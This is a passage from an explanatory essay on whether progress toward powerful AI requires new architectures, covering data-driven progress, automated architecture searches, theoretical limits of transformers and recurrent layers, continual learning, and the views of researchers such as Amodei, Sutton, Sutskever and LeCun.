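Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress has come from data. He saw 2022 to 2024 largely as a period of scaling up, though he noticed larger laboratories starting to adopt bigger architectural changes, such as DeepSeek's compressed form of attention.

In September 2026, Patel and Han tested the idea experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each stage between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At $10^{19}$ operations, the newest data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe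 reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

These recipes are all for transformers, so the result doesn't conflict with a large gain from replacing LSTMs. It is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes within the transformer family have saved little at small scale. The 3.7 figure is an upper limit on architecture's contribution, because a recipe also includes the optimizer, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. Patel and Han also report a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, well below the 44 times that multiplying the two separate savings would give.

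Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made larger runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting longer contexts into memory. Small experiments don't detect these benefits because small models don't run into those problems. Careful data selection, by contrast, may matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text.

### Automated searches for new architectures

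If one architectural change was worth as much as a several-hundred-fold increase in computing, finding another would be valuable, and several groups have used language models to search for one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-ARCH, a system of language-model agents that propose new linear-attention layers, write the code, train the models and analyse the results. They gave it summaries of about 100 earlier papers and started it from DeltaNet.

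ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, each trained on 1 billion tokens. In these experiments, 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet and passed the system's filters. The researchers scaled up about 150 of them to 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. Finally, they trained five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The table compares the best of the five with three designs by people. The first accuracy column averages eight tests that the system also used during its search, and the second averages six new tests.

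| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Tests used in the search (%) | New tests (%) | All 14 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 17.00 | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.84 | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba-2 | 16.66 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | 15.77 | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

The best design improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba-2's gain of 0.34. The design keeps DeltaNet's memory, adds paths that process nearby tokens, and uses gates that let several paths stay active at once.

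The improvement is 1.52 points on the tests that guided the search but only 0.25 on the new ones, so part of it may have come from selecting designs that happened to do well on the first group. Even the three-to-one ratio is based on small numbers. Gated DeltaNet has lower perplexity than DeltaNet but a lower average score, mostly because it did 6.6 points worse on one test of yes-or-no questions. That difference alone moves the 14-test average by almost 0.5 points, half of the best design's total gain. The lower perplexity is more convincing evidence that ASI-ARCH found something useful.

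Each of the 105 designs only had to beat the existing baselines, so they aren't 105 successive advances. The comparison also doesn't show a compute saving, because the system stopped a run for slowness only if it took more than twice as long as the baseline. A design could have beaten the baseline while using considerably more computation. The table doesn't include a transformer.

Later searches address some of these problems. *ASI-Evolve*, a system from March 2026, extended automated search to training data and training algorithms, and its report gives the same near-threefold ratio for linear attention. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a search by 16 agents based on GPT-6 Astra, each with a background in a different scientific field. The agents had 80 rounds to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent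 successor to Gated DeltaNet. This time every model received the same amount of training computation, so designs that needed more computation per token trained on fewer tokens. The researchers also rejected any design whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's.

The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a recurrent vector to the matrix memory. The vector contributes to the output regardless of the query, while the matrix is still read using the query. The agents found the design in models with 150 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, with a budget equivalent to training Gated DeltaNet on 100 billion tokens, it still beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category, including retrieval.

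These systems can evidently improve on a recurrent layer with little human guidance. They are less suited to finding an advance as large as the transformer, because both screened their candidates with small models, where a design whose advantage grows with scale may look ordinary or even do worse. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility for research in general. ASI-ARCH dropped every design that failed to beat DeltaNet at 20 million parameters, and the researchers tested only about 150 of the 1,350 that passed at a larger size.

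### Loss, capability and uneven tuning

All the loss-based estimates of savings assume that two models with the same loss are equally useful. DeltaNet is a counterexample, since it nearly matched a transformer's perplexity but not its recall. Neither saves much over the other when judged by loss, but the transformer might save a great deal when judged by recall. Liu, An and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments with agents. When they rewarded the agents only for better next-token prediction, the improvements carried over less reliably to other tests.

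Benchmarks distort the picture in a different way, because developers can train towards them. Neither measure covers what happens after pre-training very well. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the computing to reach the same scores on science and mathematics tests. That gain came from a new way of training and using models, and is larger than any that Gundlach and colleagues measured from refinements to the transformer since 2017.

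Unequal tuning can bias a comparison in either direction. People have spent years finding good settings for transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs. They chose a single-layer LSTM after a two-layer version did worse, and they say better settings could narrow the gap or change the exponents. They also calculated the LSTM's gradients over only 32 tokens at a time, which makes long-range patterns harder to learn. However, the short, 128-token texts may have favoured the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind transformers later in the context.

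The same framework distinguishes an architecture that reduces the computing needed from one that is necessary. If an old architecture stops improving before it reaches some level of performance, no amount of computing will get it there, and the new architecture's advantage is infinite. Gundlach and colleagues found no such barrier for LSTMs. The fitted irreducible loss was close to 1.9 for all three kinds of network, so with enough computing an LSTM would eventually match any transformer on average loss. In practice, though, an architecture that only reduces the computing needed can become the only feasible one if its advantage keeps growing. Extended to $10^{26}$ operations, about the size of today's largest training runs, the same fits imply that an LSTM would need around 100,000 times as much computing as a modern transformer, although that number isn't trustworthy because it lies far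 beyond any experiment.

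## What transformers with fixed weights cannot do, and which remedies need a new architecture

Two networks can have nearly the same average loss and still differ on particular tasks, as DeltaNet and the transformer did on recall. Researchers have therefore looked for tasks that a transformer can't do with any weights, to find out whether a new architecture is ever necessary. Two candidates are following long chains of dependent steps and retaining what the model learns after release. Exact recall is also hard for some networks, but the proven limit applies to recurrent alternatives to the transformer.

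### Tracking five shuffled balls

Five balls, A to E, are in a row. Swapping the balls in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5, gives C B E D A. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives E B A D C. Because the order matters, a model that reads a long list of swaps can't find the final row by counting how often each one occurs. A light switch is easier to track, since an even number of flips always leaves it as it was.

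William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC$^0$. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth, the longest chain of gates between input and output, stays fixed as the input grows. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input, and a gate can take a majority vote over any number of signals. Transformers fit this description because each layer works on all positions at once, so a longer text makes the computation wider but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any architecture that parallelises as well as the transformer to have similar limits.

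Their proof assumes that the number of bits in each stored value grows with the logarithm of the text's length. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extended the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

The class NC$^1$ allows circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more objects is as hard as any problem in this class, because every other problem in it can be converted into one about shuffled objects. If a transformer could track the balls through lists of any length, TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ would be the same class. Most theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it, so the transformer's failure is certain only if they are right. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that it is still unknown even whether TC$^0$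 equals P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the problem with the balls also arises in more useful tasks: following chess moves given as pairs of squares, running Python code that swaps variables, and keeping track of who holds which coin in a story.

The theorem concerns lists of unlimited length, so it is less restrictive than it sounds. Two successive swaps combine into one rearrangement, so a network can merge the list in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. A transformer with dozens of layers might have enough depth for every list that fits into its context, if training led it to this method, which is a big condition. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, transformers with a fixed number of layers didn't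 learn to track the objects, while a simple recurrent network learned to do so with one layer.

### Recurrent layers that can and can't swap

An ordinary recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to its state after every token, so 1,000 tokens give it 1,000 steps in sequence. Mamba and similar layers leave out the nonlinearity so that they can train in parallel:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

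Token $j$ then contributes $A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j x_j$ to the state at time $t$. In Mamba, each $A_t$ is diagonal, and diagonal matrices have the same product in any order. A shallow circuit can calculate that product all at once. Merrill and colleagues prove that such models stay within TC$^0$ if the matrices are diagonal or don't depend on the input. Plain linear attention uses the identity matrix for every $A_t$, so it has the same limit, as does a TTT layer that reduces to it.

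A swap needs a matrix that mixes different entries of the state, and the delta rule supplies one. Writing a value of zero under a key $k$ with strength $\beta$ changes the memory $W$ to

$$W\,(I - \beta\, k k^\top)$$

Suppose the first five columns of $W$ represent the five balls, and the key is $(1, 0, -1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. At a strength of 1, columns 1 and 3 both become their average, so the memory no longer distinguishes the two balls. At a strength of 2, the two columns swap. The original DeltaNet limits the strength to between 0 and 1, so it can't swap them.

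*Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) reviews several ways around the problem. DeltaNet and Mamba can both learn the light-switch task if their transition matrices are allowed to have negative eigenvalues, which for DeltaNet means strengths above 1. DeltaProduct applies several delta-rule steps per token, so it can solve the five-object problem even if each token names an arbitrary rearrangement, which may take four swaps. The paper adds a comparable update to Mamba-3, whose developers had tested it on the light-switch task and modular arithmetic but not on the five-object problem.

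These remedies are strictly new architectures, though the changes are small. Merrill and colleagues' version, which uses a full transition matrix that depends on the input, learned the five-object task with a single layer and can still be trained in parallel. They leave open whether such layers are practical in large language models.

Test-time training also adds sequential steps, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. But TTT-E2E updates only once per 1,000 tokens, and between updates it has no more depth than its layers provide, so its weights can't track a swap at every token.

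### Writing the steps down

A transformer can also track the balls by writing out the row after every swap. Each written token carries the result of the last layer back to the first, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this extends what a transformer can compute. The table combines their results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, for an input of $n$ tokens.

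| Reasoning tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC$^0$ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC$^0$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Any task with a fixed number of possible states, including the balls, but nothing that takes much more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

For 1,000 swaps, the model has to write about 5,000 letters. A few lines of reasoning about a long list would barely help, because they add too few steps.

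The positive results assume idealised attention and slightly unusual normalisation, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much compute to be practical. Still, written reasoning requires no new architecture, and most current language models already use it. On tasks like this one, a better recurrent layer would mainly reduce the number of tokens needed.

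Looping layers adds depth without generating any text. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 200 million parameters in which each of 12 layers could run several times in a row. After each run, a small learned component estimates the probability of stopping, and the layer's output is an average of the intermediate results weighted by those probabilities. One of the models they compared these with has 36 separate layers and does as much computation as 12 layers run three times. They measured performance on maths by loss per byte of text, where lower is better.

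| Model | Maths loss (bits per byte) | Common-sense accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 2.163 | 47.7 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 runs each | 1.687 | 50.1 |
| 12 layers, up to 7 runs each | 1.659 | 49.8 |
| 36 separate layers | 1.801 | 52.3 |

The looped model did better than the deeper one on maths but not on common sense, which depends more on stored facts and so benefits from extra parameters. Adding learned memory slots, with about 10 million parameters in total, raised common-sense accuracy to 51.1 per cent and lowered the maths loss to 1.616. These slots stay fixed during use, so they hold only knowledge from training, not information from the prompt. The later layers learned to loop more than the early ones, although the training objective neither rewarded nor penalised extra loops.

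Frey and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and a lower loss on maths text doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. A model limited to seven runs has a fixed depth, so in theory it remains in TC$^0$. For the model to track lists of any length, the number of runs would have to grow with the list. Looping is an architectural change because it alters how the layers connect, but every block is still a transformer block.

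### What a fixed-size memory can't copy

A recurrent layer has a different weakness, and the proof needs only counting. Suppose a model has to read a random string and then repeat it. If its state consists of $b$ bits, it can be in at most $2^b$ different states when the string ends. With $D$ possible tokens, there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$. Two strings that lead to the same state also lead to the same output, so the model gets at least one of them wrong. It follows that

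$$P(\text{exact copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on copying for every model with a fixed-size state, however many parameters it has and however long it computes. If the state is 10 bits too small to hold the string, the model can copy at most one string in 1,024. Unlike the theorem about shuffled balls, this result doesn't depend on a conjecture.

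They also show how a two-layer transformer can copy text. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the original text and outputs the token that follows. The method works unless that sequence appears more than once, and it can handle strings whose length is exponential in the number of attention heads. It needs a cache that grows with the text, but the counting argument implies that no method could copy arbitrary text with much less memory.

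The bound is seldom the main obstacle for current models. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E has 88 million changing weights, and a text of 128,000 tokens takes about 2.2 million bits at 17 bits per token. Even at one usable bit per weight, those weights could hold 40 times that much, yet the larger TTT-E2E model recalled almost none of the planted strings that had left its window. Besides having enough capacity, a model's updates must store such strings in a form the model can read back.

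Jelassi and colleagues' experiments also support this. They trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than the Mamba models. With training strings of up to 50 letters, all the models eventually learned the task. When tested on longer strings, Mamba and an LSTM dropped to zero accuracy almost as soon as the length passed 50, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more slowly. The transformers also failed when the researchers put long repeated passages into the strings, which suggests that they had learned the look-up method.

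The same difference appeared in pre-trained language models. Pythia, a family of transformers, did much better than Mamba models of similar size when asked for one person's number from a phone book in the prompt, although Mamba had lower perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of text.

Full attention is the obvious remedy, so this limit is a reason to keep part of the transformer. Another remedy is to let the model search the original text again, because the bound applies only if the model reads the text once and can't go back. Together, the copying results and the shuffled-balls example give a reason beyond efficiency to use hybrids, because attention layers can look up exact passages, while suitable recurrent layers can track a changing state without writing out every step.

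### Can a frozen model keep learning?

A model with fixed weights loses what it learned from a conversation once the text leaves its context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories.

Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that transformers with fixed weights lack more than storage. One example is a transformer that learns to imitate a game-playing program while that program improves over a million rounds of training on the video game Breakout. The program improves because an algorithm keeps changing its weights. The transformer's weights are frozen once its training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations alone, which Byrnes considers impossible in practice.

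Pre-training is also imitation, in this case of human writing. On this argument, it can teach a network what people know without giving it their ability to keep learning. A continual learner would have to be built and trained as one, with a learning algorithm that never stops running. Byrnes grants that developers might add such an algorithm around a language model, but then the learning would come from that algorithm, not from imitation. He also doubts that language models could put new concepts into their weights by training on their own output.

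One reply is that frozen weights don't rule out learning within a prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023, before their work on MesaNet, that linear attention can perform a step of gradient descent on examples in its context. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then asks about 3. A model $y = wx$ that starts at $w = 0$ and takes one step of size 0.2 on half the squared error reaches

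$$w = 0.2\,(1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4) = 2$$

and predicts 6. A linear attention layer with the inputs as keys, the answers as values and the same scaling computes

$$0.2\,\big(2 \cdot (1 \cdot 3) + 4 \cdot (2 \cdot 3)\big) = 6$$

which is the same calculation in a different order. Further layers can take further steps. But as a commenter on Byrnes's post points out, the number of steps in a single pass can grow only in proportion to the number of layers, however long the context is. A million weight updates in sequence don't fit into 100 layers. This is the problem of the shuffled balls again, and one proposed remedy is the same: the model can write notes and read them later.

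Byrnes doesn't think notes are enough, and he explains why with a thought experiment. A language model is trained on a library with linear algebra and everything that builds on it removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, it must already understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and it has to build up all of this from scratch in each pass through its layers. Its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks. But a student changes as she studies, so next month she can understand a page that baffles her today.

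A critic in the comments replies that a model could write explanations suited to its own early layers. Those layers could turn a good explanation into a rich internal representation, which the KV cache would keep available to later tokens, much as updated weights would. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing these explanations and for trying another when one fails. The critic concedes that current models are bad at this and that the training might be very inefficient. But he doubts that automating AI research requires learning anything as deep as a new field of mathematics, because models already know so much from pre-training.

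The theorems about written reasoning show that a transformer that writes enough steps can simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, which supports the critic's view of what is possible in principle. Byrnes accepts that a language model could emulate a computer in this way, but says it wouldn't understand what the computer was doing. His claim is therefore a prediction about what training will produce, and he notes that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

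He suggests a cheaper test with game-playing agents. Researchers would train an imitator on records of another agent's learning that stop before that agent reached its best performance. If the imitator kept improving beyond the best performance in the records, it would have learned how to learn. Existing studies don't settle the matter. Commenters cite OmniRL, which trains on many generated tasks and then adapts to new ones with its weights frozen, but it doesn't outperform good agents trained specifically for those tasks.

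### Retraining, adapters and forgetting

Developers already update models by retraining them, and a reader of the publication Transformer points out that they can continue pre-training rather than start from scratch. Another commenter on Byrnes's post argues that a succession of models learns from its mistakes even if no single model does, since complaints about one version influence the next. But this is slow, and a company's private code or an employee's working habits may never reach the next version's training data.

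TTT-E2E meets Byrnes's demand that a model be trained from the start to learn, because its outer loop prepares it for weight updates. But continual learning requires a model to keep what it learns, and TTT-E2E, like most TTT methods, resets after each text.

Several methods make updates last without changing the transformer's basic design. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes one in which the same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student's contains only the task. The student generates an answer, and training moves its predictions at each point in that answer towards the teacher's. This moves knowledge into the weights that the model could previously use only with the demonstration in its context. Because the model generates its own training text, the updates may also disturb its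 other abilities less than training it to imitate someone else's text would.

Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network to produce a LoRA adapter from a document. That network has learned to predict the result of the gradient steps, so Doc-to-LoRA can skip them at the time of use. Byrnes doesn't count this as continual learning. An adapter can last as long as its owner keeps the file, but storing facts from documents is much easier than building one new concept on another for months.

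Lasting updates also risk catastrophic forgetting. In the TTT-NTP experiments, further training, with no updates during use, lowered the average RULER scores of three of the four released models by 4 to 8 points. Part of the decline may come from unsuitable training data rather than forgetting.

Some of this loss may be recoverable. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* discusses findings that a network can often regain an old task fairly easily if researchers retrain only its output layers, which suggests that much of the old knowledge was still there. Hinton and Plaut saw a similar recovery in 1987 after partial rehearsal. The article also describes loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning makes a network worse at learning new tasks. A system that never forgot anything could therefore still fail at continual learning.

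*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* separates a reinforcement learning agent's stored knowledge from its ability to use that knowledge. The agent has a world model, which predicts what will happen, and an actor, which chooses what to do. After the agent had lost a skill, the researchers froze the world model and trained the actor on episodes the world model generated. Reinforcement learning on these episodes did not restore the skill in any of the three runs. The skill returned in all three when the actor was instead trained to imitate episodes that the world model had generated and scored, without any new contact with the environment.

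When the researchers mixed this rehearsal into training, the agent retained a series of four tasks and a series of eight, each in all three runs. Ordinary replay of old experience failed every time on the four-task series. The runs were few, and the agents aren't language models. But the method added no parameters as the number of tasks grew, so in this case a change in training was enough to prevent the forgetting.

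## Who thinks powerful AI needs a new architecture, and why

Theorems about circuits and copying show a network's limits on particular tasks, but not how much human work depends on those tasks. The best-known people in the dispute argue mostly from how earlier methods scaled, how people and animals learn, and which jobs current models still do badly.

### Amodei and the "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the present approach is probably enough. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he describes a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever new methods matter little and seven things matter a great deal. These are the amount of computation, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps rewarding more training, and two conditions that keep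 the calculation numerically stable. Under this hypothesis, the design of a network's layers could matter a great deal only by affecting the last two.

His main evidence is that models improve steadily with more reinforcement learning, as they did with more pre-training. In reinforcement learning, scores on tasks such as mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time. He expects models to generalise more broadly as reinforcement learning covers more tasks, as they did when pre-training data became more varied. GPT-1, which learned largely from fiction, generalised poorly to other text, while GPT-2, which learned from a wide sample of the web, generalised much better. Reinforcement learning started with contest problems and code and is now spreading to many other tasks.

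A logarithmic trend can also support pessimism, because each further gain requires ten times the resources of the last. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel complains that reinforcement learning has no well-fitted public scaling law like the one for pre-training. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that laboratories would need about a million times more reinforcement learning for a gain similar to that from one GPT generation to the next.

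The hypothesis also assumes a good architecture. Amodei wrote it in the year the transformer appeared, and the estimates of past progress suggest that switching from LSTMs to transformers saved more computation than any change since. If so, the design of the layers has mattered a great deal at least once, though Amodei could reply that it need not matter as much again.

He is more cautious about learning on the job. He calls it a puzzle that models need trillions of words when people need far fewer, and suggests that pre-training does part of what evolution did for us. But he doubts that the puzzle matters in practice. A programmer who joins a company may take months to learn its code, while a model can read the code into its context and start work. Patel answers that programming is unusual because so much of what a newcomer has to learn is already written down.

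A context would have to hold roughly 15 million words to cover six months of work, counted as about 1,000 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A million words would cover about 67 hours, or a little over eight working days. Nobody spends a whole job reading, so this is only a rough comparison. Amodei says that longer contexts are a matter of engineering, mainly of storing the KV cache. On his view, layers that shrink the cache could bring powerful AI closer but aren't necessary for it.

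Amodei puts the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" at 90 per cent within ten years, and at about 50 per cent within one to three years. He sees a good chance that somebody will solve continual learning within a year or two, but he expects to get most of the way to the "country of geniuses" without it.

Amodei's predictions about AI capabilities have been good so far, but his record on their effects is less clear. In 2023 he predicted that within three years a model would be hard to tell from an educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agrees this came true, but says he had expected such a model to automate much of office work, which it didn't. Amodei also said in 2025 that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code, and says this has happened at Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code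 merged in May 2026. Even so, Amodei estimated in February that coding models had sped up work by only 15 to 20 per cent overall.

### The Bitter Lesson and its author's doubts

People who favour scaling often appeal to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research in which researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first but later limits progress, until a general method that can use much more computation overtakes the program. Chess programs with deep search beat those built around human strategy, and the same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

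In the essay, Sutton recommends search and learning, the two methods he thinks can make use of unlimited computation. He doesn't recommend transformers or language models, or say that architecture is unimportant. His computer vision example includes networks that use convolution, which is an assumption about images that people built in. A new architecture that made better use of computation would fit the lesson.

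Sutton doubts that language models are the right general method. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he grants that they use enormous amounts of computation, but points out that they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, as AlphaZero, which learned without human games, overtook AlphaGo.

Sutton's deeper objection is about goals. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen if it acts. When it answers a question in ordinary use, it gets no signal about whether the answer was good, and an unexpected reply from the user doesn't change its weights. A squirrel acts, sees the result and adjusts. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

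Patel replies that imitation can be a starting point. In an example he borrows from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, a person in the Arctic can't work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation copies the last and makes small improvements. He says a language model could likewise begin with what people know and then learn from experience, and that reinforcement learning on mathematics already gives it a goal. Sutton answers that mathematics is closer to planning, because the consequences follow from the assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be discovered. He also says that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become trapped by it.

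AlphaGo is a poor example of such a trap. Starting from human games made it weaker than AlphaZero, but it still became better than any person. Similarly, language models might reach a superhuman level first even if learning from experience alone works better in the end. Sutton also calls the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that needn't hold for the next.

### A gap in learning, with no particular layer to blame

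Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks current models generalise far worse than people. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models resemble the first student, he says, because their developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

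Poor generalisation could explain why models do so well on tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first. Sutskever suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, design training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to pass. This would matter less if models generalised well, because practice on one kind of task would help with others.

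He also tries to rule out evolution as the explanation for human learning. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may inherit much of what they need to drive a car. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. The argument isn't conclusive, because programming may draw on older abilities such as language and planning, but it is still a problem for Amodei's suggestion that pre-training stands in for evolution.

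Sutskever talks about training recipes and value functions rather than criticizing attention. Value functions estimate how well a task is going before it ends, so a model that spends a thousand steps on a hopeless approach could learn from the mistake at once instead of waiting for a final score. But he thinks value functions would only make training more efficient. He says he has opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them in detail, so outsiders can't judge whether it would need new layers.

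Patel thinks current models fall short because they lack continual learning. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending over 100 hours trying to get language models to edit transcripts and choose clips for his podcast. They did a passable job but never got better at it. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written advice. No student would learn to play that way, however good the advice became. He thought AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment if progress stopped at its mid-2025 level.

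His later essay also argues that AI companies' spending shows they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. The companies pay for thousands of training environments that teach models to use a browser or a spreadsheet, which would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such things at work. Amodei answers that Anthropic wants enough variety to produce general skill, as pre-training did, and isn't trying to cover each program separately. An employer might also prefer a model that already knows how to use a browser even if it could learn, so the spending is weak evidence of what the companies expect.

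Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist, who said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argued that the job contains hundreds of such small tasks, each a little different in the next laboratory, and that people are valuable because they don't need a training process built for every one, which nobody would do.

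Two replies accept that models need to learn but deny that this requires a breakthrough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and memory files may be enough, since newer models use them better. However, it reports that Kimi K2.5 brings up an irrelevant note just because the note is at the start of the context, while Claude ignores it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues instead that lasting weight updates may be closer than people assume.

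A reader commenting on Patel's later essay suggests that a company's models could learn as a group. Thousands of copies would collect experience, identify the skills they lacked, build training tasks and update the next version. Such a group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn faster. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't work for skills that nobody can practise in parallel, such as winning a war.

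The same commenter argues that AI systems could shorten the search for a better learning method. If the problem would take another 5 to 15 years at the present pace, systems that write all the code and help analyse experiments might cut this to between one and three. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how children learn, but the system would only need to speed up human researchers. Automated searches have so far produced modest improvements to recurrent layers, far short of the better learning method the commenter has in mind.

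Patel's own forecast is fairly near-term. He gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes end to end by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. He expected an early, broken version of "continual learning (or test time training — whatever you want to call it)" to appear first. But most test-time training resets after each input, so it leaves out the hard part of continual learning, which is retaining what was learned. Asked when a system would learn as well as a person, Sutskever said 5 to 20 years.

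### World models and mixed systems

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models alone won't produce human-level AI. He wants a different kind of system that learns how the world works from sights and sounds as well as text, then uses that knowledge to plan. His start-up, AMI Labs, is trying to build world models of this kind, which predict the results of an action.

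His proposal for training them is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token, and many video models predict pixels. A JEPA first compresses its input and then predicts the compressed form of what it hasn't seen. In a simple version, the loss is

$$\ell = \lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is what the system has observed, $a$ is an action, $y$ is what comes next, $E$ is the network that compresses and $P$ is the network that predicts. Suppose a camera watches a car drive past a tree on a windy day. A model that predicts pixels has to guess the position of every leaf. A JEPA can leave the leaves out of $E(y)$ and concentrate on the car. The freedom to leave things out also creates a problem, because a network that gave every scene the same description would have no error at all. JEPA training therefore needs some safeguard against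 this.

The argument for world models rests largely on how little experience people need to learn. The Transformer article's author passed a driving test in Florida after about 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles and still make strange mistakes. A system that could try out actions in its own world model might need much less trial and error. Meta's V-JEPA 2 gives some support to this, since a robot using it moved unfamiliar objects on command. But so far this kind of planning works only for short, specific tasks.

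Waymo is questionable evidence against language models, since its cars aren't controlled by a chatbot and do learn from experience. The comparison shows that machine learning in general needs a lot of data, which is closer to Sutskever's complaint than to LeCun's. Critics of language models also aren't the only ones pursuing world models, as Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it planned to build very large ones.

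Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, expects powerful AI to combine neural networks with another kind of system. The usual candidate is one that uses explicit symbols and rules, so it can apply a rule exactly, even to unfamiliar cases. Ben Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog Hyperon project, similarly wants neural networks to share a store of knowledge with programs for logical inference and evolutionary search. In both approaches, a language model could be one component but not the whole system.

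The reply is that developers can connect a transformer to such tools without replacing it, as AlphaProof's developers did with a proof checker. Marcus could reasonably count AlphaProof's Olympiad results as a success for mixed systems, and Amodei could count them as a success for a scaled-up transformer with a good source of rewards. The results don't settle the disagreement, because it is partly about what to call the system.

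### One word for several kinds of change

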